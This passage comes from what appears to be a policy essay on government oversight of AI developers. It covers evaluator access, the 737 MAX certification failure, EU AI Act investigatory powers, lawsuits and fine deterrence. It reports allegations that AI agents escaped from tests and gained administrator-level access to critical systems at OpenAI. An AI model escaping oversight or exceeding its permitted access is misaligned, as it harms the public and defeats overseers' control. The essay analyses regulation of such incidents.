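The employees feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. Their concern that colleagues would be afraid to talk to evaluators is harder to test, because such staff will not appear in any count and an evaluator cannot easily tell a guarded employee from one who has nothing to report.

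SB 53 would only partly protect the three. As safety staff, they may well count as covered employees. If Korbak warned his managers about a danger of the kind the law describes, and could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. If OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR, the law would not help him directly, because METR is not a protected recipient.

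A legislature could close this gap by expanding the list of recipients to include evaluators whom the developer has admitted or the state has accredited. The information would still have to concern the evaluator's task, and the evaluator would have to keep genuine trade secrets confidential. Developers could do much of this by contract, without a law. They could tell staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators, and have someone outside management, such as a board committee, review the evidence before dismissing anyone over such a conversation.

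## What the government must be able to do itself

Protecting people who report problems helps only if someone in government can use what they report. Officials have to judge whether an audit report is sound, demand whatever is missing and make the company act on it. Gujarat's audits failed partly because the pollution regulator barely read the reports.

Suppose auditors report 80% of the violations at the companies they examine, agency staff understand the importance of half of those, and the agency has the power and the will to act on half of the ones they understand. Then only 20% of violations have consequences for the company. Perfect auditors would raise this to 25%, while staff who understood every report would raise it to 40% with the same auditors.

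### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but delegates much of the work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, manufacturers' employees carry out checks on the agency's behalf. According to World of Aviation, Boeing used this programme to certify the 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found inherent conflicts of interest among these "authorized representatives", who acted for the FAA while working for Boeing.

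The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail about four times as far. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

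Boeing had not classified MCAS as a safety-critical system. In preliminary findings quoted by Good Morning America, the House committee said this reduced attention to MCAS as something new, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change. But the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the agency's main certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not know about it.

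One of Boeing's authorized representatives also raised concerns inside the company in 2016, including about MCAS activating repeatedly. Business Jet Traveler reports that the representative did not tell the FAA and that the concerns did not lead to adequate design changes.

The inspector general's later report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An auditor who checked only compliance with the process would have found nothing wrong.

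The FAA did not act decisively even when it had better information. In December 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency had told pilots how to respond to a failure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened three months after the analysis.

### The case for delegation, and what changed

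Delegation saves the government from hiring thousands of specialists. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate subcommittee that doing all the certification work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A manufacturer's engineers also know the design well, and they can approve routine changes without waiting for a government official. Elwell's successor, Stephen Dickson, said the system was not broken but conceded that it could improve.

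The 2016 warning supports part of this argument, because an employee with delegated authority noticed a problem before any aircraft crashed. The warning didn't reach the FAA because the FAA depended on a company in a hurry to deliver aircraft to pass it on. The FAA also had few people to look for such warnings. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS to the FAA, and the agency approves each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA may not delegate decisions about critical systems until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

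In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This saves staff time and lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own.

The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. But the inspector general still doubted that the agency could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing, and concluded that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*).

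AI developers also decide which changes are important enough to report to the government. A regulator could rely less on their judgment by requiring them to report any large change in a model's abilities, tools or permissions, whether or not they consider it dangerous. It would also need to let evaluators and developers' safety staff contact officials directly.

### What the European Commission can demand

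Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, investigate developers of general-purpose models and order changes.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any other information needed to assess compliance | It must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines | Requests in August and again in the autumn |
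| 92 | Evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so; request access to it, including source code | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating serious risks across the EU | None |
| 93 | Request compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate | None |

If the AI Office suspects that a developer has understated how often its agents escape from tests, it can start with informal talks, which the act calls a structured dialogue. It can then send a formal request for information under Article 91, and the Commission can fine the developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

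If the answers don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. An official scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert about a serious risk. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or by other technical means, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a risk across the EU, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding. Article 93 calls its measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

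The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

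On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine models itself (etailment, 2026, *EU-Kommission*) and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing (Mätzler). In the meantime, Article 92 lets it use outside experts, but many of them may depend on the same developers for access in their other work.

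On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said companies had filed incident reports but she still lacked complete information. Her officials had learned of some cases from the press, and she said developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

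The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers.

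The Commission's authority over internal models is also uncertain, and a court may have to settle it. Some lawyers argue that the act covers models on the market but not models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Under that reading, the Commission could investigate an escape but might have no power to inspect the test beforehand. The opposing argument is that Article 55 of the act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

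### Testing by invitation

The British and American testing institutes cannot compel a developer to let them examine a model. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government said in the 2023 paper introducing it that it is not a regulator. In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading developers had not yet given it access to models before release, although they had agreed to such testing at a summit months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let it test models before release, and its technical staff can themselves judge much of what they find.

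In June 2025, the US Commerce Department gave its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national security risks. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway argues that CAISI is not independent of industry, because it describes itself as companies' main point of contact in the government.

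CAISI has also had trouble keeping staff at work. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* says that senior officials dismissed a new director within days, and that the rest of the staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a crisis over powerful new models. The author, a former White House AI adviser, states that the essay does not represent OpenAI's view.

The same essay says that the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. It argues that a nominally voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system whose requirements not even the officials running it knew. If so, the government had strong influence over releases but lacked the expertise to say what would make a model safe enough. Britain has the opposite problem, because its institute can discover a danger but cannot order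 a developer to fix it.

Voluntary testing still has an advantage, because a developer may show an early model to an institute that cannot impose fines but hide it from an enforcement agency. But the developer can withdraw when it expects a bad result, which is when the government most needs to see the model. A government could keep voluntary testing for early advice and give a regulator a separate right to demand access when the developer refuses or the institute warns of a serious danger.

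### Investigations and lawsuits

Law enforcement agencies can demand information from a developer that has not agreed to share it. On 30 September 2026, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can order companies to provide documents and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the order. It usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency sues or settles.

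State officials have acted more openly. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California went further and sued OpenAI in November under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

California alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI (International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face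 Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims.

Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but International Business Times UK points out that the 80 are OpenAI's own reports to the state, not confirmed cyberattacks. The number therefore depends on how closely OpenAI monitored its agents and what it counted as losing control. A developer that monitored its agents less closely could have reported fewer incidents with no better safety record.

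A lawsuit can uncover information that an embedded evaluator never sees. If the case proceeds, the state can use pretrial discovery to seek internal messages and question managers under oath. Bonta says the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company lacks transparency. That is also an allegation, but such evidence could test it.

Litigation is a poor substitute for regular oversight. It usually starts after something has gone wrong and can take years, by which time the company has probably replaced the model. The parties may settle and keep much of the evidence confidential. A company may also search less diligently for incidents if it expects prosecutors to use its reports against it.

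### Whether the fines are large enough

In the inspection game, a company complies if *p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *c*, where *p* is the audit rate, *d* is the detection probability, *F* is the fine, and *c* is what the company saves by shirking. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue saves *c* = $10 million a year by not monitoring its agents. The table shows how likely the government must be to catch the developer if the government always imposes the maximum fine.

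| Law | Maximum fine | Required chance of catching the violation (*p* × *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | More than 100%, so the fine cannot deter it |
| California SB 53, 20 violations | $20 million | 50% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover | $600 million | 1.7% |

If each audit had a 50% chance of detecting the neglect, the Commission would have to audit the developer only about once every 30 years to deter it. California could not deter the developer even with a perfect audit every year, unless a court counted the neglect as at least ten violations.

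Regulators seldom impose the maximum, though. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, another EU law, according to etailment. That law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and Google's parent company takes in about $400 billion a year, so the fine was less than 3% of the maximum. If the Commission set AI fines at 3% of their maximum, the developer in the example would pay $18 million, and the required chance of catching it would rise to 56%. With *d* at 0.5, even yearly audits would not be enough, so the Commission would have to detect more violations or impose larger fines.

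The EU's fines also deter smaller companies less when the saving is the same. A developer with revenue of $500 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, the act's alternative ceiling. If it also saved $10 million, the Commission would need roughly a 60% chance of catching it to deter it.

California's lawsuit relies on a different penalty, of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. With two named defendants and 80 incidents, the total would be up to $400,000 if a court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant. A court could count many more violations, for instance if it found that OpenAI had misled many customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost far more than the penalties.

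Withdrawing a model could cost a company even more. If the developer with $20 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, all from one model, three months without sales there would cost it $1 billion. But European customers would also lose the model, and Bloomberg notes that a formal investigation alone could increase tensions with the United States. A developer may therefore doubt that the Commission would withdraw a widely used model except in an emergency. A withdrawal would also do little about a model the company uses only internally.

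### Public or private auditors

The government could employ auditors itself instead of relying on private ones. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, including those for aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the risks were high and uncertain, checking was expensive, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more where there were many products to check and standard methods for checking them.

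They draw three questions from this pattern. Is the audit critical enough to require an auditor independent of the company? Who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary skills, staff and access? Which kind of auditor fits both answers? For advanced AI, they recommend dividing the work as follows.

| Type of audit | Who should do it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with deep access to the model for critical risks | Public officials or experts the government appoints | Dangerous information, costly checks, serious potential harm |
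| Governance and most security practices | Private auditors under public oversight | Established methods and available specialists |
| Standard tests through questions and answers | Private auditors under public oversight | Easier to automate, little sensitive information |

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure which systems worked best. They assume that an effective system matches the auditor to the industry's risks. They also class aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, yet the FAA did not fully understand a critical system on the MAX. An agency's formal responsibility is therefore weak evidence of how much its officials know.

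Public auditors can hold security clearances and handle secrets about weapons that a company should not pass to an ordinary contractor. Their pay does not depend on the company they audit. But clearances take time, and citizenship requirements can exclude foreign specialists. Governments also struggle to match industry salaries. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector.

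Public employment does not prevent capture. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the MAX's recertification, after both crashes. Governments may also depend on an industry's success. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, but officials elsewhere might hesitate to damage a company that supports their budget.

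Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of public auditing staff, with up to a dozen examining a single threat. They call this a rough estimate, scaled to a $25 billion American industry. If an agency assigned 12 people to each of four threats at each of five developers, it would need 240 people. At an assumed $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $60 million a year, or $12 million per developer. That is close to the smaller contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's funding plan.

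Recruiting 240 qualified people from such a small field would be harder than funding them. An agency could start with a smaller team that repeats some of the private auditors' tests and examines the most dangerous capabilities itself. The agency that runs California's register of auditors will need such staff too, because it cannot investigate a poor audit without people who can recognise one.

Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medicine learned from continued access to companies' information. They used what they learned to write more standardised guidelines, and over time private auditors could take on more of the work. An AI regulator that leaves all the testing to private firms from the start would have less opportunity to learn what such guidelines should require.
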